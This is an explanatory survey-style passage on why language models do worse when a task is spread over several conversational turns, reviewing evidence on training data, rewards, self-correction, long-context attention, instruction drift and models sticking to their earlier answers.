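Newer training mixtures can contain far more conversation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes one model's fine-tuning data, in which multi-turn user–assistant interactions make up 15.10% of the examples and 24.53% of the tokens. These conversations run up to 32 turns and involve a simulated user. If the number of turns were the main problem, models trained on mixtures like this should have a much smaller multi-turn gap, but leading developers rarely publish the counts needed to check.

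### Many turns without much conversation

Turn counts also reveal little about what happens in the turns. UltraChat is a synthetic set of about 1.5 million conversations, and Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues found that only 11.83% of its samples contain any question from the assistant. The share with a clarifying question must be lower. When the researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on a filtered version, its agreement with human experts about when to use grounding acts showed no trend over ten checkpoints. One would expect this result if a model could learn little about grounding from the data.

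The way developers generate synthetic conversations can make it pointless for the assistant to ask questions. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan et al., 2025) produced about 15,000 conversations in two steps. A language model first wrote all of the user's messages, then wrote all of the assistant's replies with the full list of messages in view. For the replies, the model was instructed to avoid unnecessary follow-up questions. The simulated user couldn't have answered an unexpected question, because its next message was already written.

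This method also removes most occasions for withdrawing an answer, because the model writing the replies has access to the user's later messages and can avoid answers they would overturn. An assistant trained on these replies learns to imitate a writer with access to the whole conversation, but in use it has only the messages so far.

### Whether better conversations help

Chen, Guan and colleagues also tested whether conversations make better training data when they are more consistent, meaning that replies fit the earlier dialogue and stay on topic. They took three sets of about 10,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a collection of chats shared by users, and fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on each. Language models then scored the results out of 10.

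| Training conversations | Consistency | Single-turn ability | Multi-turn ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low consistency | 5.33 | 6.60 | 6.86 |
| Random sample | 6.55 | 7.61 | 7.81 |
| High consistency | 6.70 | 8.04 | 8.03 |

Multi-turn scores were 1.17 points higher with more consistent data, but single-turn scores rose even more, by 1.44 points. The consistent conversations were probably better examples in general, so this is weak evidence that models learn something specific to conversation from consistency.

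Training on the new synthetic set gave a similar result. Qwen-2.5-7B scored 8.38 on multi-turn tasks, against 8.12 with the best of the four rival datasets, and 8.07 against 7.86 on single-turn tasks. The model that judged the responses had also written the training conversations, so it may have favoured its own style. An assistant can also stay consistent with its earlier replies without recovering, as it does if it sticks to "3 hours" after hearing about the melting snowballs.

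*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) better isolated the effect of multi-turn data. It compared a model's reply to a request at the end of a conversation with its reply to the same request on its own. A judge picked the better reply, so a 50% win rate for the multi-turn replies would mean no difference. For an Olmo 3 model with 7 billion parameters, the multi-turn replies won 30.1% of the time after its original SFT. Adding 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations to its training raised the win rate to 42.9%.

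General improvement explains little of this gain. Against a fixed set of strong replies, the model's win rate rose by 14.1 points in conversations but only 1.2 points on single requests. However, its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 66.7 to 61.4. When 20,000 conversations were added during preference training instead, the win rate rose from 35.0% to 44.2% and the MMLU score did not change.

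A lack of multi-turn examples therefore caused at least part of this model's weakness in long conversations. But every user message in the test was a complete request on a related topic. The model never had to ask for a missing fact or combine facts from several turns, so the experiment doesn't show whether the same data would help with the failures in sharded conversations.

### The self-correction blind spot

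The claim that training data lack withdrawn answers has more direct support. *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) tests whether models can correct an error in someone else's words but miss the same error in their own. In one condition, the user asks for 1 + 1 and says the answer is 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the experimenter starts the assistant's reply with "The answer is 3" and lets the model continue. A model that corrects the user but not itself evidently has enough knowledge to spot the mistake.

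Tsui measures the difference as

$$B=1-\frac{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{error in the model's reply})}{P(\text{correct final answer}\mid\text{same error in the user's message})}$$

If a model recovers from 80% of errors in the user's message and 20% of the same errors in its own reply, its blind spot, $B$, is 75%. The test used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with inserted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models actually made. $B$ averaged 64.5% across 14 open models without reasoning training. It was 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4, which also allowed this kind of insertion.

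Tsui attributes the blind spot to fine-tuning data in which people and models give polished answers. Counts of words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" support this. The median example in five ordinary post-training sets, including OpenAssistant and a Tulu mixture, contained none of them. In two sets of reasoning traces, the medians were 30 and 170. Reasoning traces are much longer, which inflates the contrast, but a median of zero still suggests that models see few corrections in ordinary fine-tuning.

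A training experiment strengthens the causal claim. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 5,306 short reasoning traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76.0%. More than 98% of the traces came from non-mathematical subsets, yet the model also improved on mathematics, so it had apparently learned a general habit of checking and not just the solutions to more problems.

Models can also correct themselves without any new training. Adding "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average. It raised DeepSeek-V3's accuracy from 0.567 to 0.902, close to the 0.908 of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. So the models had already learned how to continue a correction once it begins. Fine-tuning data seem to affect whether they begin one, which makes a shortage of corrections in pretraining a less likely cause.

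The inserted errors make the problem look larger than it is in normal use. Tsui took errors that models had made themselves and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of them. They may have lacked the knowledge to catch the rest, so this is a lower bound on the share they could have corrected.

It is also uncertain how much the blind spot contributes to failures in sharded conversations. In Tsui's test, the model has to interrupt its own reply, whereas a user who adds a fact gives it a new turn to reconsider. The comparison changes both who made the error and whether the model gets a new turn, and Tsui notes that the design cannot vary the two independently.

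The results for reasoning models are harder to explain this way. These models have little or no blind spot in Tsui's test, and their training includes many corrections. Yet the performance of o3 and DeepSeek-R1 dropped about as much as that of other models in the Laban experiment. Learning to revise a calculation within one reply evidently doesn't guarantee that a model will revise an earlier reply when the user adds a fact.

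### Why code is different in Intent-Eval

If conversational data matters, models should do better in areas where they have seen more of it. Intent-Eval, the late-2026 benchmark, seems to offer an example. This table shows percent accuracy when the task is given in one message, then when it is spread over several.

| Model | Code | Mathematics | Database queries | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
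| GPT-5.6-Luna | 96 → 93 | 95 → 77 | 94 → 43 | 87 → 41 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 98 → 95 | 98 → 56 | 93 → 36 | 94 → 38 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 97 → 88 | 95 → 65 | 94 → 42 | 95 → 51 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 92 → 76 | 97 → 70 | 93 → 42 | 98 → 40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 73 → 41 | 92 → 64 | 86 → 38 | 97 → 52 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45 → 25 | 76 → 34 | 79 → 22 | 93 → 56 |

In multi-turn conversation, the newest models score nearly as well on code as they do with a single message, but their scores on database queries fall by more than half. Chen, Chen and colleagues suggest that progress in conversational and agentic coding may explain the difference. In agentic coding, a model edits files, runs programs and responds to the results over many steps.

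Training data for agents include the kind of sequence that ordinary fine-tuning sets lack. *Motif 3* (2026), a report on another language model, describes training examples that keep the whole history of tool calls. The model's developers also found decisions that an earlier model tended to get wrong, and added examples in which the correct action comes after the same history. A model trained on enough such examples could learn to update a program as new requirements arrive.

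But the results for tool calls don't fit this explanation well. Agents make tool calls constantly, so agentic training should help there too, yet the three newest models in the table fall to between 38% and 51%. Claude Sonnet 5 is strong in code, but its score there falls from 88% to 58% when the user asks two questions about the required function name without changing it.

Differences in scoring could explain part of the advantage. Code gets no partial credit, but a program can pass its tests even if the model ignored some of the user's messages, as long as it guessed the missing details correctly. *SeDT* (2026), which uses code tasks from the Laban experiment, notes that incomplete specifications can already allow valid solutions. In Jay's snowball problem, by contrast, leaving out the melting gives the wrong number.

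The code tasks come from public benchmarks, and the first message contains the required function name. A strong model whose training data included the benchmark could also reconstruct much of the task from that message alone.

Lenient tests can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B lose over 40% of their code scores on the same tasks. But stronger models guess better and may remember more benchmark problems, so either of these, or agentic training, could explain their advantage. One could check this simply by giving each model only the first message and running the tests. If DeepSeek V4 Flash still passed most of them, its 95% would be weak evidence of how well it follows a conversation.

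Models may score low on the other tasks partly because they lack habits that are easy to teach. Chen, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned four small or mid-sized models on conversations that ended in correct answers, drawn from a few hundred tasks in each area. Average accuracy in the basic multi-turn condition rose by 25 points for tool calls, 11 for database queries and 3 for mathematics, but fell by 2 for code. Gemma 4's database score rose from 42% to 62%, so the conversations contained enough information to solve many of the tasks it had failed.

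Such a large gain from so few examples suggests that the models already had most of the necessary skill. For tool calls, part of what they learned may have been to end with a complete set of calls in the required format. If so, they still lacked suitable training examples, but for a narrower skill than following a conversation.

### Separating scarcity from reward

Either a shortage of examples or a reward for immediate answers would lead models to ask few questions. In the earlier worked example, rewarding a model for single replies cut how often it asked questions from 20% to about 3%. A model would behave the same way if its examples had taught it to ask only 3% of the time and its rewards treated questions and answers equally, but the cause would then be the data.

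The two causes also reinforce each other. Preference-trained models write much of the synthetic fine-tuning data, so if they have learned from rewards to ask few questions, the next model's examples can contain too few as well. Tsui makes a related point about corrections, arguing that human demonstrations and preferences both favour answers without visible mistakes.

To separate the causes, researchers would have to vary the data and the reward independently. They could fine-tune two copies of the same base model, one on conversations in which the assistant asks about vague requests and uses the replies, and the other on conversations in which the user states everything at the start. Both sets of conversations would have the same length, topics and writer. The researchers would then run preference training on each copy twice, once with rewards for the next reply alone and once with rewards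 for the result a turn later.

Suppose the first set of conversations produces a model that asks 20% of the time and the second produces one that asks 1% of the time. With the reward values from the worked example, the odds formula from the previous section predicts the following rates of asking on a vague request.

| Fine-tuning data | Before preference training | One-reply reward | Two-turn reward |
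|---|---|---|---|
| Few questions | 1% | 0.1% | 7% |
| Many questions | 20% | 3% | 65% |

If scarcity were the main cause, data would matter much more than reward, and the model with more examples would keep asking questions under either reward. One-reply training would remove most of the questions the model had learned to ask if rewards were the main cause. In this illustration, better data and a better reward are both needed.

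The same design could test recovery. In one set of conversations, the assistant would replace an early answer after the user gives a new fact. The matched set would contain the same facts and final answers but no early mistake. The researchers would compare the models' scores on sharded conversations and use a CONCAT condition to check that the models had not simply become better at the tasks.

Existing experiments cover parts of this design. Graf and colleagues added conversations but still compared single replies in preference training, and the multi-turn gap in their test shrank. Zhang, Knox and Choi kept the candidate questions fixed and changed the labels, which improved the final answers. Examples can also teach a model to ask clarifying questions. In *Clarification Is Not Enough*, Su and Healey (2026) raised the rate of correct asking from near zero to about 70% with SFT alone, although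 the answers that followed remained poor.

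## The case that models use long contexts poorly

An assistant writes each reply from the whole conversation so far, called its context, but it may not use every fact there well. Even a model trained with good examples and sensible rewards might fail to recover if the user's earlier facts have too little influence on its final answer. This could happen because attention spreads over more text as a conversation grows, because models use facts at the start and end of a context more than those in the middle, or because the effect of early instructions fades.

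### How attention spreads

Almost all current language models are built on attention, a mechanism for drawing on earlier text. When the model is about to produce a token, each of its many attention heads gives every earlier token $j$ a score $s_j$ and converts the scores into weights:

$$a_j=\frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so each new token takes some weight from the others, and a token with a higher score takes more. Suppose the fact the model needs is a single token with a score of 5, among 1,000 other tokens. If the others all score 0, the fact gets 13% of the weight, and with 10,000 others it gets 1.5%. If the others all score −5, the fact gets 96% among 1,000 and 69% among 10,000. But adding one more token with a score of 5 to the 1,000 cuts the fact's share from 96% to 49%. In principle, a single sentence that resembles the needed fact can take more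 weight from it than pages of unrelated text.

### Favoured positions

The classic evidence that the position of information affects how well models use it comes from *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2023). The researchers gave models a question and 10, 20 or 30 passages, only one of which contained the answer, and varied where that passage appeared. Models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5-Turbo sometimes scored lower with that passage in the middle than with no passages (56.1%).

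Preference training doesn't seem to be the source of this pattern. The base model MPT-30B had it too, with a difference of nearly 10 points between the best and worst positions, and instruction tuning reduced the difference to about 4. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short segments placed throughout long contexts largely overcame the loss in the middle. The favoured positions vary. In tests with up to 128,000 tokens, *HELMET* (2024) found that models generally favoured the most recent text, and that many handled the middle better than the start.

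More recent models are better in some conditions but not others. In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) placed a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of a long context. They filled the rest of the context with similar problems, either with worked solutions or without answers. The table shows accuracy with the problem at the end, then in the middle, for 50 problems per condition.

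| Model | Among solved problems, 64,000 tokens | Among unanswered problems, 8,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 100% → 96% | 100% → 68% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 94% → 96% | 98% → 78% |
| GLM-5.1 | 96% → 98% | 100% → 64% |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 100% → 68% | 100% → 44% |

Three of the four models handled 64,000 tokens of solved problems well, but all four had trouble with 8,000 tokens of unanswered ones. They may not have identified which problem to solve. In five older models, 76% of wrong answers matched the answer to a neighbouring problem when the target problem was in the middle, compared with 22% when it was at the end. When the researchers repeated the target problem at the end of the 8,000-token context, all nine models scored within 4 points of their normal accuracy for problems at the end.

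### Length and competing text

A model may also find a fact in a long context and still fail to use it. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by putting the facts at the start, the question at the end and up to 30,000 tokens of essays in between. Llama-3.1-8B could copy out the facts and question exactly for 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems, but its accuracy on them was 24.2% lower than without the essays.

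Du and colleagues then hid the filler from the attention mechanism but kept the facts and question just as far apart. The model could not attend to the hidden tokens, so diluted attention could not explain a drop in scores. Llama's accuracy on school mathematics still fell from 86.1% to 66.5%. Larger commercial models, tested with visible blank spaces instead, mostly held up better. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the mathematics problems and Gemini gained 6, but Claude lost 68 points on the general-knowledge questions.

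Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that hidden filler doesn't measure the effect of length, because hiding text leaves gaps that don't occur in training. Liu asked small models to find a four-digit code in a long text. With 32,000 tokens of visible, neutral text, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model was right 96–99% of the time. Hiding the same text lowered its accuracy to 48–54%. This is good evidence that neutral text does little harm when a model only has to look something up. Reasoning may be more vulnerable, but Liu's only test of it with visible neutral text stopped at 4,096 tokens, where the loss was 1.6 points.

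When the filler consisted of similar statements about codes, accuracy fell to 11–21%. Liu attributes this to competition for attention, and the attention left on the correct statement predicted failures much better than length did. However, most of the drop came from statements that gave a different code for the same item, and nothing in the task indicates which code is right, so even a perfect reader would have to guess. In conversation, people usually make clear which statement holds, so the test probably exaggerates the harm from competing text.

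*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) also found little harm from length alone. Models had to process many items in one prompt. Adding enough irrelevant text to more than double the prompt's length barely changed their success rate, as long as the number of items stayed the same.

### Instructions that fade

Developers often begin a conversation with a system prompt, a set of instructions that the user normally doesn't see. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, tested how long models keep following such instructions. They gave each of two copies of a chatbot its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French, and had the copies talk to each other. At each round, they replaced the latest message with a test question and used a short program to score the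 reply, for instance by checking whether it was in French.

Llama-2-chat-70B and GPT-3.5 drifted noticeably from their instructions within eight rounds, and Llama even began to follow the other chatbot's instructions. In a smaller Llama model, one head's attention to the system prompt stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. If the added text were simply diluting attention, it would have fallen steadily with each token, so the other speaker's words seem to matter more than the amount of text.

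Li and colleagues tested whether attention contributes to the drift by raising the system prompt's share of the model's attention from $\pi$ to $\pi^k$, with $k$ between 0 and 1. With $k=0.5$, for example, a share of 9% becomes 30%. The model followed its instructions better but scored somewhat lower on general knowledge. This is evidence that attention contributes to the drift, but Li and colleagues think the underlying problem is that developers train models on continuous text and single exchanges, then use them in open-ended dialogue. If they are right, the drift is partly a result of the training discussed in the previous two sections.

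### Neglected turns and added turns

The Laban experiment includes one task with long inputs, in which the user supplies new documents at each turn and the assistant writes a summary with citations. The citations roughly indicate which turns the model is using. In two-turn conversations, Laban and colleagues found that 48% of citations went to documents from the first turn and 49% to documents from the second. By the eighth turn, 20% went to the latest documents, but only 8% each to those from the second and third turns. An even split would give each turn about 12%. All the models neglected the middle turns to some degree, though stronger models generally neglected them less.

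Intent-Eval also tests longer conversations in which the task stays the same. Chen and colleagues repeated the user's interruptions up to four times, in two-message blocks. Each block was either two questions about a requirement or a proposed change that the user then rejected. The table shows average accuracy for four small and mid-sized models on 372 tasks.

| Blocks added | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
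|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clarifying questions | 47.58% | 43.95% | 41.53% | 40.12% | 39.45% |
| Rejected changes | 47.58% | 32.19% | 27.08% | 25.87% | 26.81% |

Four blocks of questions lowered performance by 8.13 points and four rejected changes lowered it by 20.77, even though both add eight user messages. The content of the added messages therefore matters more than their number. The assistant's replies may have differed in length, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Length alone may not explain even the 8.13-point drop, since the questions also invite the assistant to discuss an incomplete problem.

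The first block, a single rejected change, lowered performance by an average of 15.39 points, and the next three lowered it by only 5.38 more in total. This doesn't rule out dilution, because two messages lengthen a short conversation proportionally more than a long one. But it does mean that one exchange can seriously harm performance even in a short conversation.

### Short conversations

The main difficulty for this explanation is that the multi-turn gap appears even in very short conversations, including two-turn conversations and those about arithmetic problems of a few sentences. GPT-4o's average on the Laban mathematics problems fell 26 points, from 93.8 in a single message to 67.9 in sharded conversations. In the test by Du and colleagues, it lost 7 points on problems from the same collection when 7,500 blank spaces separated the facts from the question. The tests differ in other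 ways, but a conversation about Jay's snowballs would normally be much shorter than 7,500 tokens.

Position doesn't explain the failure either. In the snowball example, the user mentions the melting in the last message, where models usually use information better than in the middle. An assistant that still answers "3 hours" has failed to use the most recent fact. If position were the main problem, repeating all the facts at the end should fix it, as it did for Zhang, Huang and colleagues. But in sharded conversations, this recovers only part of the loss.

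Models perform almost as well when the same pieces are joined in one message, as in CONCAT, so they can combine the pieces when they arrive together. Length could still explain some of the loss in conversation, because the single message is shorter than a conversation that includes the assistant's replies. A stricter test, discussed later with other edits to the conversation history, replaces those replies with other text of the same length.

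A large gap between single-message and sharded scores evidently doesn't require long inputs. For the 13 models that Laban and colleagues tested on the summary task, whose instructions run to tens of thousands of tokens, the average score fell by 36% between the single message and the sharded conversation. The same models lost 59% on database queries and 29% on arithmetic, both with much shorter inputs. If length were the main cause, one might also expect the summary task to show the largest drop. Length may still have lowered both summary scores, since the single message contains all the documents too.

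Models can also do worse early in real conversations for reasons other than length. In *THREADMED-QA*, Munnangi and Savage (2026) gave models questions from online exchanges between patients and doctors. The original exchanges averaged about 700 tokens. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third. When the researchers replaced its earlier replies with the doctors' much shorter ones, it scored only 50.0 on the third question. Munnangi and Savage conclude that scores fell mostly because the later questions were harder. Their test compares different questions, so it doesn't measure the multi-turn gap, but it provides no evidence that a shorter history would have helped.

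### Long chats and agents

Length is a more plausible cause of failures in chats that last for hours, in conversations about large documents and in the work of agents, whose contexts fill with search results and program output. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) compared 26 models' answers to questions about documents at context lengths of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The median loss at the longer length was 10.4 points, and most models invented answers more often when asked about things that were not in the documents. Such losses could add to the multi-turn gap when a user supplies many documents during a chat.

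*Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search* (2026) found that four flagship models, given long search tasks, gave up or offered uncertain wrong answers well before reaching their context limit. When methods were used to keep the context shorter, the models continued searching.

Even for agents, length is only part of the problem. *ProgramDistill* (2026) tested nine models on coding tasks that required a series of repairs, each depending on earlier ones. Tasks with more repairs usually had longer contexts, but even among runs with similar context lengths, success fell as the number of repairs rose. Performance also kept falling after the fourth level of difficulty, although most of the growth in context had occurred by then. A shorter log would therefore probably help some agents, but it would not remove the difficulty of making many interdependent decisions.

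## The case that models commit to what they have already written

Even a very short sharded conversation includes the assistant's own earlier replies, which the single message lacks. When the user mentions that Jay's snowballs melt, the context already contains the answer "3 hours" and the working behind it. The model may build on that answer and keep to it, even though the new fact has made it wrong.

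### How an answer becomes input

A language model gives a whole text a probability by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the tokens before it:

$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid w_{<t})$$

To write a reply, the model chooses a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats the step. Its own words therefore become input for everything it writes later, just as the user's words do. Write $u_k$ for the user's $k$th message and $y_k$ for the assistant's reply to it. In the snowball conversation, the model draws its fifth reply from

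$$P(y_5\mid u_1,y_1,u_2,y_2,u_3,y_3,u_4,y_4,u_5)$$

In CONCAT, which puts the same pieces in one message, the model draws its only reply from $P(y\mid u_1,u_2,u_3,u_4,u_5)$. Apart from the layout, the multi-turn conversation differs only in including the model's four earlier replies. If the probability of "5 hours" is 0.93 without those replies and 0.65 with them, they have lowered it by 28 percentage points.

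This explanation has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, generating text token by token makes such losses unavoidable, because the model can't delete a wrong answer and must condition on it. Better conversation would then require a different kind of model. In the weak version, commitment is a learned habit of continuing in line with earlier text, which different training could change.

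### Why the strong claim does not follow

The formula alone can't establish the strong claim, because it holds for every way of writing. *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains that the chain rule of probability turns any distribution over texts into a series of next-token steps. That includes the texts of a careful writer who writes "3 hours", learns about the melting and then writes "No, 5 hours". A model could read its own wrong answer and still give "5 hours" a probability of 0.99. The formula allows an earlier answer to affect a later one, but it doesn't fix the size or direction of the effect.

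A related argument, which Bachmann and Nagarajan attribute to the computer scientist Yann LeCun among others, concerns the accumulation of errors. If each token has a probability $\epsilon$ of being wrong, the probability of writing $L$ tokens without an error is about

$$(1-\epsilon)^L$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token reply has only a 13% chance of being free of errors. But a model can still reach the right answer if it notices a mistake and corrects it, and a new message from the user is a good opportunity to do so.

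Bachmann and Nagarajan identify a different problem in training. During ordinary next-token training, the model predicts each token from the correct text before it, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. They demonstrate one consequence with a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point and the model has to write down the one that reaches a given goal. Once the model sees the first step in the training text, it can predict the rest by following the only available connection, so it learns to follow a path without learning to choose one. Models of two architectures failed the puzzle, though training them to predict several tokens at once solved it in some settings. The puzzle tests planning, not whether a model can correct errors, but it shows how training can make a model good at continuing from a given start and poor at judging whether the start was right.

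The self-correction blind spot is stronger evidence against the strong claim. Models often correct an error in the user's message but leave the same error uncorrected in their own reply, although they generate text token by token in both cases. In two models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Tsui also measured the average difference between internal activations when the error was the model's own and when it was the user's. Shifting the activations along this average difference made the models correct more of their own errors. The architecture processes all tokens in the same way, so the models must have learned to treat the two roles differently.

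A model may also keep a wrong answer because it wrongly assesses that answer as correct. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) reports that models can retract their own incorrect answers but seldom do. The researchers read and altered models' internal activations and found that a model tends not to retract an answer it represents internally as correct. For Jay's snowballs, this would mean that the model could retract "3 hours" but has failed to reassess it in light of the melting.

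### Early answers and final scores

If models commit to their earlier answers, they should score lower when they answer too soon. Laban and colleagues grouped their sharded conversations by when the assistant first attempted an answer. They could do this only for code and mathematics, because in the other four tasks models nearly always attempted an answer on the first turn. The table shows average scores by how far into the conversation the first attempt came.

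| Model | 0–20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% | 80–100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36.0 | 41.4 | 56.2 | 65.6 | 90.4 |
| o3 | 21.0 | 37.9 | 51.9 | 58.4 | 68.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 39.5 | 43.1 | 53.5 | 66.4 | 50.2 |
| Average of 15 models | 30.9 | 40.5 | 51.7 | 60.4 | 64.4 |

On average, the group of conversations in which models made their first attempt latest scored more than twice as high as the group in which they made it earliest. However, DeepSeek-R1, OLMo-2-13B and, very slightly, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in the latest group than in the one before it.

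A later first attempt is more likely to be right whether or not models commit to their answers, because the assistant has more information by then. However, an assistant that answers early also receives the remaining facts and can try again, and the conversation is scored on its best attempt. If wrong answers did no harm, conversations with early first attempts should score nearly as well as those with later ones.

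Other differences between the groups are harder to rule out. The averages mix code with mathematics, and models may answer earlier on some kinds of problem than on others. Ending the conversation after a correct answer could also exaggerate the contrast. If Laban and colleagues measured progress against the turns that took place, a correct first attempt would always fall in the last group, however few facts the user had given. The table is therefore consistent with models committing to what they have already written, but it can't show how much harm an early answer does.

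Comparing runs of the same task avoids some of these problems. Laban and colleagues sorted each model's ten runs of an instruction by the average length of its replies. On code, the runs with the shortest replies scored 55.3 on average and those with the longest scored 42.5. On database queries, the figures were 43.8 and 31.3. Only tool calls showed the opposite pattern, with scores rising from 41.5 to 50.8. The researchers suspect that long replies contain more assumptions, which the model later confuses with the user's requirements. But failure could also cause longer replies, since unsuccessful conversations continue for more turns and answers tend to grow with each attempt.

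That growth suggests that models patch their old answers instead of starting again. For code and database queries, the first attempt in a sharded conversation was about as long as an answer to the complete task, but later attempts grew steadily longer. Correct final programs averaged 850 characters, compared with 668 for correct programs written from a single message. Correct database queries were 14% longer than those written from a single message. These comparisons don't show that material left over from earlier attempts causes wrong answers, because they include only correct programs and queries.

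### Contextual inertia

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Contextual Inertia* that commitment is the main cause of the multi-turn gap. They define contextual inertia as a model's tendency to stick to its earlier reasoning even when new information has made part of it invalid.

One of their examples concerns the cost of John's physical therapy. The user says that John went twice a week for six weeks and that each session lasted two hours. Before learning the price, the assistant suggests that insurance might cover 80% of the cost, though the user never mentioned insurance. When the user gives the price of $125 an hour, the assistant correctly calculates a total of $3,000, but then treats its earlier assumption about insurance as fact and answers $600.

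To find out how common this is, the researchers had GPT-4o rate how closely each final answer resembled the previous reply in its logic and steps. Most final answers resembled it closely, and the distribution of ratings was nearly the same for correct and incorrect answers. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro as the rater gave similar results. This suggests that models mostly succeeded when their previous reply already took a broadly correct approach, and seldom by departing from that reply.

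A good answer can closely resemble the one before it. An answer that keeps the same method and changes only the numbers scores 4 out of 5 on the rating scale, which the researchers count as strong inertia. But if the user has just corrected a number, a good assistant should answer that way.

The same paper contains evidence that reusing earlier work can help. In one set of mathematics conversations, the user adds missing facts one at a time. In another, the user states the whole problem with wrong numbers and then corrects them. All four small models that the researchers later retrained scored 3 to 12 points higher on the second set. This is surprising if models simply repeat wrong answers, because the first answer in the second set is almost certain to be wrong. But that answer usually has the right method, so the model only has to replace the numbers. An answer to an incomplete problem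 may have the wrong method or, as with John's insurance, an invented condition. The harm seems to come mainly from earlier work that the model needs to restructure.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o to attribute each wrong final answer to one of three causes: an earlier reply that was wrong, an earlier reply that looked correct but was misleading, or a new mistake in the last turn. It traced 70–90% of errors to earlier replies. The share was also above 70% for GPT-5-mini and the reasoning model o3.

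That figure probably overstates how much commitment contributes. The researchers used a second judge for the similarity ratings but not for the causes, so the attribution depends on GPT-4o's judgment alone. An early reply in these conversations nearly always contains an incomplete or wrong answer, so GPT-4o could easily attribute a later mistake to that reply even when the model would have made the same mistake without it. Establishing the cause requires removing the reply and running the last turn again, as the editing experiments discussed later do.

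The choice of tasks also raises the share of errors caused by earlier replies. The researchers included only tasks that the model got right more than 70% of the time when it received everything in one message. This is a sensible way to study the effect of conversation, but it excludes the hard problems on which new mistakes are most likely. Suppose earlier replies cause 80% of errors on the included tasks and 40% on the excluded ones. If each group produces half of all errors, the overall share is 60%.

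Repeated sampling gives some further evidence that models' commitment to what they have written is not absolute. On average, when the user added facts gradually, the chance that a single attempt was correct fell by more than 20%, but the chance that at least one of eight attempts was correct fell by less than 7%. Chen, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the models can still solve the problem, but that the conversation shifts their most likely answer away from the correct one.

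Part of the contrast is arithmetic. If a model's success rate on a problem falls from 80% to 60%, its chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts falls only from 99.9997% to 99.93%. Still, the result counts against the strong claim, because it means an unhelpful history usually makes the right answer less likely but still possible. A retrained version of the model in John's case, given the same history with the invented insurance, answered $3,000.

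### Rejected and replaced requirements

Models can also keep using proposals and requirements that the user has withdrawn. In Intent-Eval, Chen, Chen and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved in the basic multi-turn conversation but failed once the user had proposed a change and then rejected or accepted it. Across ten models, the rejected proposal appeared in 446 of 748 such failures after a rejection (59.63%), and the replaced requirement appeared in 201 of 649 after an accepted change (30.97%).

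Two examples show how this happens:

- **A rejected value:** Jairus earns $0.80 per task and Jenny earns $0.50, and each completes 20 tasks. The user suggests $0.90 for Jairus, then rejects the idea. GPT-5.6-Luna used $0.90 anyway and answered that Jairus earns $8 more, when the correct answer is $6.
- **A replaced value:** Greta receives $2,400, saves half of it and spends 20% of it on a car payment. The user changes the 20% to 21% and confirms the change. Claude Sonnet 5 kept 20% and answered that $720 was left, when the correct answer is $696.

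The percentages measure confusion only approximately, because an automatic check searched the whole reply for the outdated content, including explanations and code comments. A reply that mentioned the rejected $0.90 only to dismiss it would still count as confused if its answer was wrong for another reason. A comparison with correct replies would show how often models mention such content harmlessly.

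Greta's case looks like commitment to an earlier answer, but Jairus's is less clear. If models mainly kept to their first version of a task, accepted changes should lower accuracy more than rejected ones, because a rejection leaves the first version unchanged. But rejected changes lowered multi-turn accuracy by 8.06 points, and accepted changes lowered it by 5.55. The model may work through the proposal when the user raises it, then keep to this more recent calculation. Or it may treat anything the user has mentioned as a requirement.

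The single-message version of the test helps separate these possibilities because it contains no earlier replies for the model to stick to. Rejected proposals still lowered accuracy by 7.52 points and accepted ones by 5.74, about as much as in conversation. So models can be confused about what still applies without having written anything themselves, and their earlier replies may add little to this problem.

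The loss varies widely between models. By the benchmark's figures, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B lost about 20 and 19 points when a single message rejected a proposal, and together they account for nearly two-thirds of the average loss. Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash lost only about 2 points each. For these two stronger models, spreading the unchanged task over several turns lowered scores by about 34 and 40 points, and a rejected proposal in the conversation lowered them by only another 2 to 3. Confusion over rejected proposals is therefore a small part of their difficulty with conversation.

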